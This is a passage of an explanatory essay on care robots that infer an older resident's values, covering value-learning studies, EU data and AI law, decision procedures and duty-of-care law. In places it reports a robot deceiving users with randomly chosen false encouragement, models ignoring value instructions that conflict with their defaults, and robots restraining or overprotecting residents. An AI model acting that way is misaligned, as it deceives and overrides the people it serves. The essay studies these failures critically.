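The model can score a value too low because the person never mentioned it, and this error is especially relevant to Ruth. It gave one participant two out of six for caring about a secure and stable country because the subject had never come up, but he had given himself five. Ruth may never mention privacy because nobody has invaded hers yet, and a robot that took her silence for indifference would invade it.

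When the participant read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it. Yun and colleagues describe this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and several other participants noticed the same danger. This bias undermines the affirmation process, a problem the 2017 experts didn't raise. If the robot tells Ruth, fluently and with examples, that she doesn't much mind being interrupted, and then asks whether that's right, her "yes" may be very weak evidence that it is. It would be safer for the robot to ask Ruth how she feels about interruptions before showing her its guess.

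People's own survey answers are an imperfect measure of their values. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the survey and one from the model, a quarter preferred the model's. Some realised that they had misread survey questions. One thought that a survey can make people look better than they are, while a chat shows only what happens to come up.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that even trained people agree only moderately about which values a text expresses, which suggests why the task is so hard. It also cites evidence that a language model agrees with the human consensus more often than a single human annotator does. That is useful for labelling texts, but strangers who agree about which values Ruth's remarks express could still be wrong about what she values.

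*Value Faces* (2026) deals with the problem of silence by telling models to record "no data" when a conversation has no bearing on a value. Twelve models rated the same 245 conversations, and their ratings differed by an average of 0.84 points on a five-point scale. This agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since the models could all make the same mistake. The project mainly studies how the values people express change from one relationship to another. Ruth may be stoical with her nurse, sharp with her daughter and funny with the man across the corridor, so a robot that hears her only with the nurse will take her to be stoical.

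*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that which value a model mistakes for another can matter more than how often it makes mistakes. One of its examples is a model that mistakes conformity for security, and so interprets following a rule as avoiding a threat. If Ruth leaves her door open because the home asks residents to, a robot with this bias might conclude that she is frightened and start checking on her at night.

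### Learning rules by asking a few questions

Systems do better when they ask people narrower questions. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built CLIPR, which learns preferences from a short conversation. It looks at examples of the tasks ahead, works out which preferences would affect them, asks about those and writes the answers as rules in plain English, such as "Always serve drinks cold". It then uses the rules to choose between actions that would all satisfy the request.

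They first tested it on three sets of household tasks, with a language model playing the user according to a fixed list of preferences:

| Task | Correct with no information about the user | Correct with CLIPR |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting ambiguous kitchen requests | 50.3% | 83.3% |
| Deciding where household objects belong | 28.0% | 47.8% |
| Choosing which item to fetch | 30.8% | 67.1% |

The second row is a useful corrective to the first, because people have many small, arbitrary preferences about where things go, and a handful of questions can't cover them all.

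Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then answered up to five questions and tried the system on kitchen scenarios. It chose correctly 84.0% of the time in scenarios like those it had prepared for, and 87.3% of the time in less familiar ones. A rival method that kept the transcript of the conversation, without turning it into rules, was correct 69.5% and 85.3% of the time. The difference in less familiar scenarios was not statistically significant. Nearly all participants (96.7%) agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

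CLIPR also partly answers the "insufferable" objection. After the first conversation, it asks for more information only when its accuracy falls unexpectedly below its usual level, and it adopts a new rule only if the rule does at least as well on the decisions made since the last change. Participants found this less effort than a method that learned from continual feedback. Because the rules are in English, a nurse could read "knock in the evening" and cross it out. In Poulsen and Burmeister's 2017 survey, 82% of the people who completed it wanted to be able to change how their robot made decisions.

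Two of CLIPR's assumptions fit Ruth badly. It requires feedback after every decision on whether it chose correctly, which restores some of the pestering it otherwise removes. It also assumes that preferences stay the same. If Ruth stopped enjoying surprise visits last week, the earlier visits she welcomed would count against the new rule. Hyk and Saisubramanian designed the check to guard against misleading answers, and it rejected most of the proposed changes when a simulated user deliberately gave such answers. But a robot can't easily tell a misleading answer from a real change in preference.

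A dozen good rules about Ruth's preferences might be enough for routine care. The reason for the robot to learn her values is that they should carry over to situations no rule covers, such as the first visit from a hairdresser. CLIPR's high score on unfamiliar scenarios doesn't settle whether they do, because those scenarios tested the same underlying preferences, such as hot or cold and healthy or indulgent, in new settings. So far, systems can learn people's preferences in the kitchen quite well, but they are much worse at learning what matters to people in life.

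### What the robot has to see

The robot has to sense everything that helps it interpret Ruth's behaviour, such as whether she is dressed, in pain or afraid of someone. An early study of the drawbacks of this sensing came from South Korea. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) designed a teddy-bear robot called Dori for frail people living at home, and consulted 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff about it.

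One of their dilemmas concerned Mr A, who has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so that the robot can monitor him, but doesn't want it to watch him undress. The care workers mostly saw observing and filming him as a necessary part of care. The medical staff also leaned towards accepting observation, but were roughly neutral about filming, which they thought could undermine his dignity. The two groups differed most clearly over what the robot should do if he tells it to stop filming. On whether it should stop at once, the medical staff averaged 5.28 and the care workers 3.82, where about 4 is neutral.

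To protect privacy, the robot's designers had Dori's software reduce the camera image to the positions of the person's joints, something like a moving stick figure. This is an improvement because a stick figure can show a fall without showing a naked man. But it still shows that he is on the toilet, and for how long. The camera also has to take the picture before the software can simplify it, so Mr A has to trust that nobody keeps the original.

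A second dilemma involved a man who refuses his lunchtime tablets because they make him sleepy. Both groups opposed giving up at the first refusal. Dori therefore prompts three times, then stops and reports the refusal to family and medical staff. This reporting is also a drawback of sensing, because the man can no longer skip a tablet without others knowing.

The team based Dori's ethical settings on the care workers' views because the robot would take over part of their job. This choice is questionable, since the care workers were less willing than the other group to let Mr A turn the camera off. No older people were interviewed, and the team assumed that they would have the same goals as their families. The study is good evidence that two caring professions can disagree about the same camera, but it doesn't show what Mr A would have said.

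### Health data in European law

In the European Union, a robot that collects this kind of information falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits the use of especially sensitive personal data, which includes data about health, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and the provision of health or social care under a duty of professional secrecy.

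A record of Ruth's falls and tablets is health data. A list of her value priorities can be sensitive too, even if it contains no medical facts. A ranking that puts evening prayers above everything reveals a religion, and one that gives great weight to LGBTIQ+ company may reveal a sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which disclose someone's orientation only indirectly can still count as sensitive, so the home can't avoid the rule on the grounds that the robot only inferred the information.

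The care exception probably covers most of what a robot needs to deliver tablets. It is less clear that it covers listening to Ruth's phone calls to find out whether she is lonely. The home might need her explicit consent for that, and given her memory loss, it would have to consider whether she understood what she was agreeing to and would still remember it a month later.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, could help residents like the gay man who has told nobody. It allows more companies and users of AI to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. A manufacturer might be able to use this permission to check whether its robot misjudges gay residents more often than straight ones, but not to build a fuller profile of any of them.

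### Emotion recognition in the AI Act

The AI Act adds rules for robots that read people's feelings. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which are data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A robot that infers from Ruth's face or tone of voice that she is embarrassed would count. A robot that learns she likes privacy because she keeps asking it to wait seems not to count, since it relies on what she says.

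Pain and tiredness are not emotions under the Act, so a robot may check whether Ruth's hip hurts without falling under these rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that pain can be hard to distinguish from emotion, because a face twisted in pain can look angry or distressed. Whether the rules cover Dori's stick figures depends on how they are used. Detecting a fall involves no emotion. If the same software inferred shame from the way someone hunched over, that would probably be emotion recognition, because the Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that the data can identify the person.

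The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and in education, with a narrow exception for medical and safety purposes that doesn't cover general monitoring of wellbeing. It classes emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk but doesn't ban it. A robot may apparently infer Ruth's emotions because she is a resident, but her home is also her nurse's workplace. In a similar case, where a system aimed at customers also picks up employees, the official guidelines require that it not track the employees. By the same reasoning, Ruth's robot shouldn't infer her nurse's emotions.

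This creates a problem for a robot trying to find out whether Ruth is afraid of someone. To notice that she tenses up whenever a particular carer comes in, the robot would have to read her emotions, which is allowed, and link them to a member of staff, which starts to look like workplace surveillance. The law doesn't explicitly prohibit this, but a care home would be wise to get advice first.

The reasons for the ban also apply to Ruth, although it does not cover her. The European Commission's *Recital 44* justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can go home at night, but Ruth depends on the people who run the robot for her meals, baths and tablets. The Act relies on its high-risk rules to protect her, which are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for emotion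 recognition and other listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text as amended, has required an organisation that uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, clearly, accessibly and no later than the first exposure. Here, those people are Ruth, her visitors and any staff in range. The organisation must also follow data-protection law. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the organisation only has to disclose that the system is operating, not what it is for. So under Article 50 alone, the home could tell Ruth that her robot reads emotions without telling her that it uses them to decide whether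 to knock. The GDPR's rules on informing people should fill much of that gap.

The duty also applies only to those who use AI professionally. If Ruth lived in her own flat and her daughter bought the robot for her, the Act would not require the daughter to tell Ruth that the robot was reading her face.

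## How does a robot choose an action from a person's values?

Even if a robot knew exactly what Ruth values, it would still have to use those values to decide whether to knock, enter or call a carer. In most robots, a programmer makes such choices in advance, for example by listing the possible plans in a file in a fixed order. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that this usually works for a robot with one narrow job, but works badly for a companion robot for an older person, whose many tasks have little to do with one another. They argue that such a robot should start from its user's values, while also following the doctor's care plan.

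Researchers have tried having the robot work from a ranking or weighting of the person's values, apply a principle learned from ethicists, or leave the choice to a general-purpose AI model.

### Working down the list

Poulsen and Burmeister's value priority list has five bands. This is the one they showed their experts, for the patient who likes people to walk straight in:

| Band | What this patient put there |
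|---|---|
| 1 (matters most) | Social connectedness |
| 2 | Autonomy and independence |
| 3 (indifferent) | Respect |
| 4 | Privacy and consent |
| 5 (matters least) | Dignity |

When the robot reaches the closed door, it looks up the patient's list of values, works out which ones matter in this situation and considers the highest-ranked first.

In the simplest procedure, the robot keeps only the options that best serve the person's top value. If more than one option is left, it compares those on the next value. This is called lexical ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

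This procedure can account for the robot's three choices in the closed-door scenario. If privacy ranks highest, the robot can neither enter nor call a carer, who would be another person in the room, so it knocks. If independence ranks highest, only calling a carer is ruled out, because that treats the patient as someone who needs help. The robot then chooses knocking over entering only if privacy ranks second or if answering one's own door counts as a small act of independence. If social connectedness ranks highest, the procedure favours entering, because this patient would most enjoy a visit. Most survey respondents approved of all three choices.

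However, Poulsen and Burmeister also expect the robot to stay outside if the sociable patient also ranks privacy or dignity highly. The strict procedure can't produce that result, because if entering is best for company, the patient's first preference, the robot enters without considering the second. They must therefore have some kind of weighing in mind, in which a strong second preference can count against a slightly stronger first one.

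The list alone can't support that weighing, because it gives only the order of the values. It doesn't show how much more the patient cares about company than about independence. It also has no rule for when two values in the same band conflict, as independence and autonomy do for someone who wants the robot to fetch every drink.

### Adding up

The obvious alternative is to give each value a weight, score each option on each value, and add up the results. Suppose Ruth puts company first, privacy a close second and independence third. The robot can go in, or it can chat to her through the door until she is ready. With invented but reasonable numbers:

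| Option | Company (weight 0.4) | Privacy (weight 0.35) | Independence (weight 0.25) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Chat through the door | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.91 |

Under strict priority, the robot would enter, because entering scores 1 for company and chatting scores 0.9. That would give up all of Ruth's privacy for a small gain in company. With the weighted sum, chatting wins by 0.91 to 0.55, and Ruth would almost certainly agree with that choice.

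The exact weights hardly matter in this example. Entering could score higher only if company weighed more than ten times as much as privacy, so the robot needs just a rough idea of what Ruth cares about. But suppose she is hard of hearing and gets no company from chatting through the door. That option's score for company drops from 0.9 to 0, and the two options tie at 0.55. The result now depends entirely on the weights, which imply that an evening without company is as good for Ruth as a visit that catches her undressed. She might agree, but she said only that company mattered most.

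Nobody has exact numerical weights for a person's values. Ruth can tell a carer that she cares more about company than about privacy, but asking her whether the weights are 0.4 and 0.35 would mean little to her. The robot could estimate the weights from her choices, but any choice it misread would distort the estimate. For example, it could treat "come in" as her preference when she said it only because she was afraid of a carer.

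Adding up scores also lets many small gains outweigh one serious loss. Suppose the robot gives ten values equal weights of 0.1 and has to decide whether to leave the bathroom door open while Ruth washes. Leaving it open scores 0.12 higher on nine of the values, because the robot can, for example, hear her better, reach her sooner and chat more easily, but 1 point lower on privacy. The weighted gains total 0.108 and the weighted loss is 0.1, so the robot leaves the door open. The problem grows as designers add trivial values, unless they also set limits that no total can outweigh.

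*No Pizza for You*, a 2017 paper by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, presents a more flexible kind of weighted sum for a simple eldercare agent that orders its user's meals. The agent can choose pizza, a frozen meal or toast, and each step in each plan is marked with its effects on the user's values. Choosing pizza adds 20 points for desire and eating it subtracts 5 for health, but walking to the local pizzeria in good weather restores 4 of the health points. The agent can therefore find the combination of a walk and a pizza, which it would miss if it judged each step separately.

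The weights in this design change over time. Each value has a target and a current level, and the level falls if nothing is done for that value. The value's importance is then

importance = relevance to the current goal × f(target − current level)

where f is a function that the designer chooses, so that a growing shortfall can start to matter gradually or all at once. After a weekend without visitors, Ruth's level of company would be low, its weight would rise, and the robot would be readier to go in for a chat. This is closer to ordinary life than a fixed ranking. One of the 2017 survey respondents remarked that what people value depends on how they feel at the time.

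But the same formula would work badly for her privacy. If the robot had spent a month knocking before it came in, her level of privacy would be well above its target, so privacy would get less weight and the robot would be more likely to walk in on her. A person can have enough company for one day, but enjoying privacy doesn't weaken their claim to it. A designer could let the weight of company vary and keep the weight of privacy fixed.

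The meal agent also treats the user's decision as just one of four values, alongside health, wealth and sustainability, so a user who asks for pizza can get a frozen meal instead.

### A principle learned from ethicists

An older method starts from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson describe each action by a row of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies that duty and negative if the action violates it. Suppose a patient refuses medicine that she needs. If the robot tells nobody, it fails to prevent harm but respects her autonomy, which gives (−1, 1). If it tells a nurse, it helps prevent harm but goes against her autonomy, which gives (1, −1). Subtracting the first row from the second gives (2, −2), so telling the nurse is two steps better at preventing harm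 and two steps worse for autonomy.

The robot then applies a principle, which is a test that these differences either pass or fail:

p(a₁, a₂) is true if (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. Each Δd is the difference between the two actions on one duty, and each v is the minimum that difference must reach. Action a₁ is preferable if the conditions in any one pair of brackets are met.

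For a refused medicine, the principle has three sets of brackets. The robot should tell someone if doing so is

- at least 1 step better at preventing harm, or
- at least 3 steps better for the patient's benefit, or
- no more than 1 step worse on harm, 3 steps worse on benefit and 1 step worse on autonomy.

If Ruth refuses her diabetes tablets, the difference in harm is 2, so the robot tells a nurse. If she refuses a vitamin pill, telling a nurse might not change the harm, but might score 2 steps better for her benefit and 2 steps worse for her autonomy. These differences fail all three tests, so the robot leaves her alone.

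*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains how a program learns these minimums through inductive logic programming, a technique that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. An ethicist enters a case and says which action is right. The program then creates a mirror image of the case, in which the wrong action is preferred, as an example the principle must reject. It starts with minimums so low that every comparison passes, then raises them until all the mirror images fail. If this also rejects one of the real cases, the program adds another set of brackets that accepts it. With the refused medicine as its only case, the program would only need to raise the minimum for harm from −2 to −1, which accepts (2, −2) and rejects (−2, 2).

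The program also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to name another feature that distinguishes them or grade an existing one more finely. This is a strength because people who disagree about a case have to work out exactly what they disagree about.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the method running on a simulated robot and a real one, a small humanoid called Nao. The Nao could charge its battery, look for tasks, keep a patient company, remind them about medicine, warn them if they refused it, or notify an overseer. It scored these actions on seven duties, including preventing harm, respecting autonomy and staying ready for use, and could sort them from best to worst about ten times a second.

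The robot sorts so often because the scores keep changing. In an imagined example from Anderson and Anderson, a resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medicine later. A delay would do little harm at this point, so the robot accepts and continues its rounds. Later he ignores a second reminder. By then, according to his doctor, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, so the robot fetches a nurse. His values haven't changed, but the delay would now do more harm.

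Five ethicists took a 28-question multiple-choice test in four subject areas, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 60% of the questions came from cases the system had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project. If all 17 disagreements were about new cases, agreement on those was only about 70%. If the project's own ethicist agreed with the system every time, the other four agreed with it 85% of the time.

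For Ruth, a bigger problem is that the principle comes from ethicists, not her. It includes a duty to respect autonomy, so her refusal counts, but only as much as anyone else's. The robot would have no reason to knock for her and walk in on her neighbour unless somebody added the residents' preferences as a feature. Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. If we asked ethicists whether a robot should enter without knocking, they would probably agree only that it depends on the resident.

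The robot could still use the principle and the priority list together. The principle sorts actions into groups, and the robot may choose any action in the top group. If knocking, entering and calling a carer were all in that group, the robot could pick the one that Ruth's own ranking favours. This would leave ethicists to determine which actions are good enough and Ruth to determine the choice among them.

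*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes a robot that consults a set of cases for each decision instead of applying a general principle. The robot helps an older adult practise sorting pills and has to decide whether to give honest feedback or false encouragement. It checks whether the person is doing acceptably or poorly and whether they are calm or frustrated, then finds the closest case in a set built from surveys of 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts. It then chooses a response at random, weighted by the survey answers. The same person could therefore do equally badly on two days and get honest feedback on one and false encouragement on the other. Disagreement among survey respondents seems a poor reason to leave to chance whether the robot deceives someone.

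### Leaving the choice to an AI model

Robots increasingly use vision-language models to plan what to do next. A designer could describe Ruth's values in the model's instructions, show it the view from the corridor and prompt it to choose an action. This needs no scores, weights or table of duties. The model can also respond to situations that nobody foresaw, but the approach helps Ruth only if the model follows its instructions.

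Han and colleagues tested this with *RobotValues*, whose 8,707 household scenes come with nearly 60,000 possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. They first let ten models choose freely, which is how they found the preference for safety over privacy. They then told each model which value to prioritise:

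| Value the model was told to prioritise | Correct choices | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The one its default choice already served | 65% to 80% | About 35% |
| A different one | 13% to 25% | About 20% |

When the instruction went against a model's default, the models did about as well as guessing. If Ruth's robot checked on people by default, telling it that she puts privacy first might not stop it.

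The models sometimes failed to identify which value an action served, but this explains only part of the result. Even when they identified it correctly, they followed conflicting instructions 16% to 29% of the time. With more specific instructions, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence" instead of a general value, the range rose only to 16% to 31%.

Extra training helped much more. Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on 70% of the scenes, and its accuracy on conflicting instructions in scenes it hadn't seen rose from 18% to 78%. So a small model can learn to follow an instruction about values. But the improvement carried over only weakly to a separate set of written questions and replies, where the same model's accuracy rose from 48% to 53.5%. It may have partly learned how this set of scenes was labelled.

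The scenes also differ from life in a real care home. AI models wrote and drew them, made up the reactions of the people in them, and used those reactions to decide which value each action served. The researchers checked about a hundred samples at each of the main stages and looked through all the remaining images, but no resident or carer decided which answers were correct. The ten models tested were small, most with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose commercial models because they wanted models relevant to robotics, and left out Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because testing it on so many images was impractical.

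Larger language models are fairly good at avoiding actions that people consider inappropriate. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 210 situations involving a companion robot at home. For each situation they saw, 100 people marked which of the robot's possible actions were appropriate, which were inappropriate and which one they most wanted. Seven large language models then chose actions for all the situations while adopting 16 personalities. The most common choice of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched a person's first choice 41.0% of the time and was one they had marked inappropriate 11.7% of the time. A random choice would have matched 10.3% of the time and been inappropriate 37.3% of the time.

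People disagreed so much that even a robot that always took the most popular action in each situation would have matched only 49.1% of their first choices. GPT-5.6 Sol's 41% is therefore close to the best a robot can do while treating everyone alike. To do better, a robot has to know something about the person it is caring for, which is the strongest argument in these results for sensing values at all.

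How much it could gain is uncertain, because people aren't very consistent either. Xu and colleagues asked each participant one of the questions twice, and only 43 of 99 made the same first choice both times. Some may have been careless or changed their minds, but a robot can't be expected to predict Ruth's choices more reliably than she repeats them.

Models given a personality still make less varied choices than people do. With equal numbers of answers, people made an average of 4.68 different first choices per situation, while each model averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. A model told that Ruth is shy and her neighbour is outgoing might still treat them more alike than they would want.

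Larger models have done worse on privacy, at least in older tests. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) gave 16 models written descriptions of what a robot could see and hear. In one test, the models had to pick the most appropriate of three actions, for example when deciding whether to start cleaning during a private meeting. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 59% of the time. GPT-5 was right 41% of the time at its higher reasoning setting, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

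In another test, someone hid a surprise present among other objects, and the robot had to clear everything away. When GPT-5 could choose between three ready-made actions, it left the present alone every time. When it had to write its own plan, it disturbed or revealed the present in 78% of trials. Newer models may well do better, but the gap is a reason for caution about the results from *RobotValues* and *InterSocialBench*, which both give the model a list of options to choose from. Ruth's robot will have to come up with its own options at her door.

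The models did much better when safety clearly had to come first. Given two options in cases such as a cry for help from a neighbour's flat, GPT-5 always chose the right one. This is reassuring for emergencies, such as Ruth collapsing, but it doesn't help her on ordinary evenings when she is only getting dressed.

A care home can't find out how a model will behave by asking it about its values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten language models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in specific conflicts. Broad social ideals mattered less in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, while practical and personal matters, such as established customs and the welfare of people close by, mattered more. A model that ranked privacy highly on the questionnaire could therefore still send the robot straight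 into a resident's room.

A more cautious design would use the model only to suggest actions and estimate how each would affect Ruth's values. The robot would then choose an action using her ranked list or a weighted sum, so a nurse could see why it had knocked and correct the ranking if it was wrong. The estimates would still come from the model, though, and changing the ranking wouldn't help if the model failed to account for the possibility that Ruth might be undressed.

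## What do duty of care, professional codes and law require?

Suppose a nurse, rather than a robot, stands at Ruth's closed door with the tablets. The nurse may know how Ruth ranks privacy and company, but she isn't free to act on that ranking alone. If she walks away and Ruth is lying on the floor, the home may face a claim. If Ruth refuses the tablets and the nurse makes her swallow them, the nurse has committed a civil wrong and probably a crime, even if the tablets do Ruth good. If the nurse tells the man across the corridor what the tablets are for, she could lose her registration.

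Poulsen and Burmeister want their robot to stay within the same limits. The details vary by country. England and Wales have a detailed statute on people who may be unable to decide for themselves, and Australia, where Poulsen and Burmeister work, has had a new aged care law since November 2025.

### Reasonable care

Duty of care belongs to the law of negligence, which determines when people must pay for harm they have caused by carelessness. To win a claim, Ruth would have to prove four things:

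1. The defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care. Courts have long accepted that care homes and nurses owe this duty to the people they look after.
2. The defendant breached the duty, by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position.
3. The breach caused the harm. If a nurse forgot to check on Ruth, but Ruth would have had the same stroke anyway and nobody could have treated it in time, the claim fails.
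4. The harm is of a kind that the law compensates, such as a broken hip.

Breach leaves the most room for argument. Under the New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002, a court considers how likely the harm was, how serious it might have been, how much trouble the precaution would have caused and how useful the activity was. The American judge Learned Hand put much the same idea as an inequality in 1947. A person is negligent if they leave out a precaution when

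B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Courts seldom put numbers into this, but doing so shows why reasonable care at Ruth's door can change within a minute. Suppose the chance that she has collapsed is 1 in 1,000 on an ordinary evening, and that when she is well she misses one knock in 20, usually because she is asleep. If she doesn't answer, the chance that she has collapsed (P) rises to about 1 in 50 by Bayes' rule. P is now about twenty times higher, while opening the door would embarrass her no more than before. A nurse could therefore be negligent if she kept the door closed to respect Ruth's privacy after an unanswered knock, even though this was the right choice before she knocked.

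English courts judge professionals by the practice of their profession. Since the 1957 case Bolam, a nurse has usually not been negligent if a responsible body of nurses would have acted as she did, and since 1997 that practice must also stand up to logical analysis. This test is hard to apply to robots because no profession has an established practice for robots at bedroom doors. A court would probably ask instead whether the home acted reasonably in giving a robot this job, setting it up and supervising it.

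That question is about the home because a robot can't owe a duty of care. Legal duties fall on people and organisations, which can be sued and can pay. The home owes Ruth reasonable care when it chooses and supervises the robot, the nurse owes her reasonable care when relying on it, and the manufacturer owes her reasonable care when designing it. Liability law determines how they share the blame. So when Poulsen and Burmeister propose to build duty of care into a robot, they can only mean giving it behaviour that lets these people and companies meet their own duties.

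Distress or embarrassment alone does not normally satisfy the fourth element, damage, in England or Australia unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. Ruth may have a valuable negligence claim if the robot waits outside while she lies injured, but she probably has none if it walks in on her undressed every night for a year. A home that programmed its robot only to avoid negligence claims would have it go straight in, so Ruth's privacy needs protection from other laws and from professional codes.

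### Why duty of care is not a duty to prevent all harm

The law requires less than care staff sometimes suggest when they give "duty of care" as the reason a resident can't do something, such as walk in the garden alone. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), an 18-year-old had ignored warning signs, dived into a shallow lake in a public park and broken his neck. The House of Lords rejected his claim, partly because it didn't think the council should have to close the beaches to everyone to stop adults taking an obvious risk. The Compensation Act 2006 allows English courts to consider whether a precaution would have prevented a desirable activity.

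Poulsen and Burmeister feared that a robot might keep patients in bed to prevent falls. This would be a legal mistake as well as an ethical one, because walking is a desirable activity, never walking again is an enormous burden, and staying in bed causes pressure sores and muscle wasting, for which Ruth could also sue.

Reasonable care can depend on what a particular person values. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), a woman who was almost blind in one eye repeatedly asked her surgeon about possible complications of operating on it. He didn't mention a risk of about 1 in 14,000 to the other eye, and she lost the sight of both. Many surgeons would not have mentioned so small a risk, but the High Court of Australia found him negligent because he should have known how much it mattered to her. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court took a similar view of warnings about treatment. Both cases concerned what patients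 are told, not how a care home manages its doors, but the courts' reasoning suggests that a home which knows what Ruth cares about and ignores it may fall short of reasonable care.

### The right to refuse

An adult capable of making the decision can refuse treatment, even if she will die without it. The English Court of Appeal held in 1992 that her reasons may be rational, irrational, unknown or non-existent. An older British code for nurses, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Code of professional conduct*, likewise required them to respect a refusal that might end in death, unless a court ordered otherwise. Someone who treats her anyway commits battery, which is unlawful touching and needs no proof of harm. Good intentions are no defence, so in 2002 a judge awarded £100 to a paralysed woman known as Ms B, whose hospital had kept her on a ventilator against her wishes.

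An Australian case tested the right to refuse treatment against a care provider's duty of care. Christian Rossiter, who had quadriplegia and lived in a Perth facility run by Brightwater Care Group, wanted the staff to stop feeding him through a tube. Brightwater feared that agreeing would be a crime, so it asked the Supreme Court of Western Australia for a ruling. In 2009 the court held that if Rossiter still refused after receiving full information about the consequences, Brightwater could not lawfully continue and would not be criminally responsible for stopping. A provider's duty of care therefore does not allow it to overrule a capable resident's refusal.

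Consent is also specific. If Ruth lets the robot hand her a towel, she hasn't agreed to let it dry her, and she can change her mind halfway through.

### When someone may be unable to decide

All of this assumes that the person has decision-making capacity, which is the legal ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs what happens when an adult may lack it. The Act begins with five principles:

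1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her.
3. An unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks capacity.
4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in her best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the same purpose in a way that restricts her rights and freedom less.

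The official text of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, as revised to March 2025, still has these principles as Parliament passed them. The Act's official notes give two examples of practicable steps: choosing a place where the person feels comfortable, and bringing in an expert to help her express her views. For Ruth, asking after breakfast instead of last thing at night might be enough.

A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so Ruth may be able to decide about a bath but not about selling her house. She only has to retain the information for long enough to decide, so she could make a valid decision this evening and forget it by morning. The Act also forbids people to conclude that she lacks capacity merely because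 of her age, her appearance or unjustified assumptions about her condition.

These rules exclude a field in Ruth's record that reads "capacity: no", which software developers might find natural to include. A robot that ignored her refusals because of her diagnosis would break at least the first and second principles each time.

If Ruth can't make a particular decision, the people deciding for her have to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and anything else she would have taken into account. They must involve her as far as they can and, where practicable, consult those who care for her. A good record of what she values would be directly useful in law. But a robot's guesses about her values can't replace asking her or her daughter, and the Act doesn't specify how much weight her values should carry against risks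 such as a fall.

The Act also protects carers who do things that would normally need consent, such as washing someone. The carer must first take reasonable steps to find out whether the person has capacity. When acting, the carer must reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that the act is in that person's best interests. The carer can still be liable for acting carelessly.

This protection is hard to apply to robots because it depends on what somebody believes at the time. If a nurse has just assessed Ruth and sends the robot in to wash her, the nurse holds that belief. If the robot decides by itself at three in the morning that Ruth can't choose and needs changing, it is hard to identify anyone who holds it. Courts might eventually accept a belief formed in advance and written into a care plan, but a home that relied on this would be taking a legal risk.

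### Restraint

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets two further conditions for restraining someone who lacks capacity. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to both the likelihood and the seriousness of that harm. Holding Ruth's arm as she steps towards a busy road could easily meet both conditions, but strapping her into a chair all afternoon because she is unsteady would almost certainly fail the second.

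Restraint includes using or threatening force to do something that a person resists, and restricting their freedom of movement whether or not they resist. A robot could therefore restrain Ruth without touching her, by parking in a narrow doorway or tidying her walking frame out of reach. An engineer might see the first as a navigation problem and the second as housework, rather than as restraint. Even a robot without arms would need rules about restraint, because it could still block a doorway.

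### Confinement after June 2026

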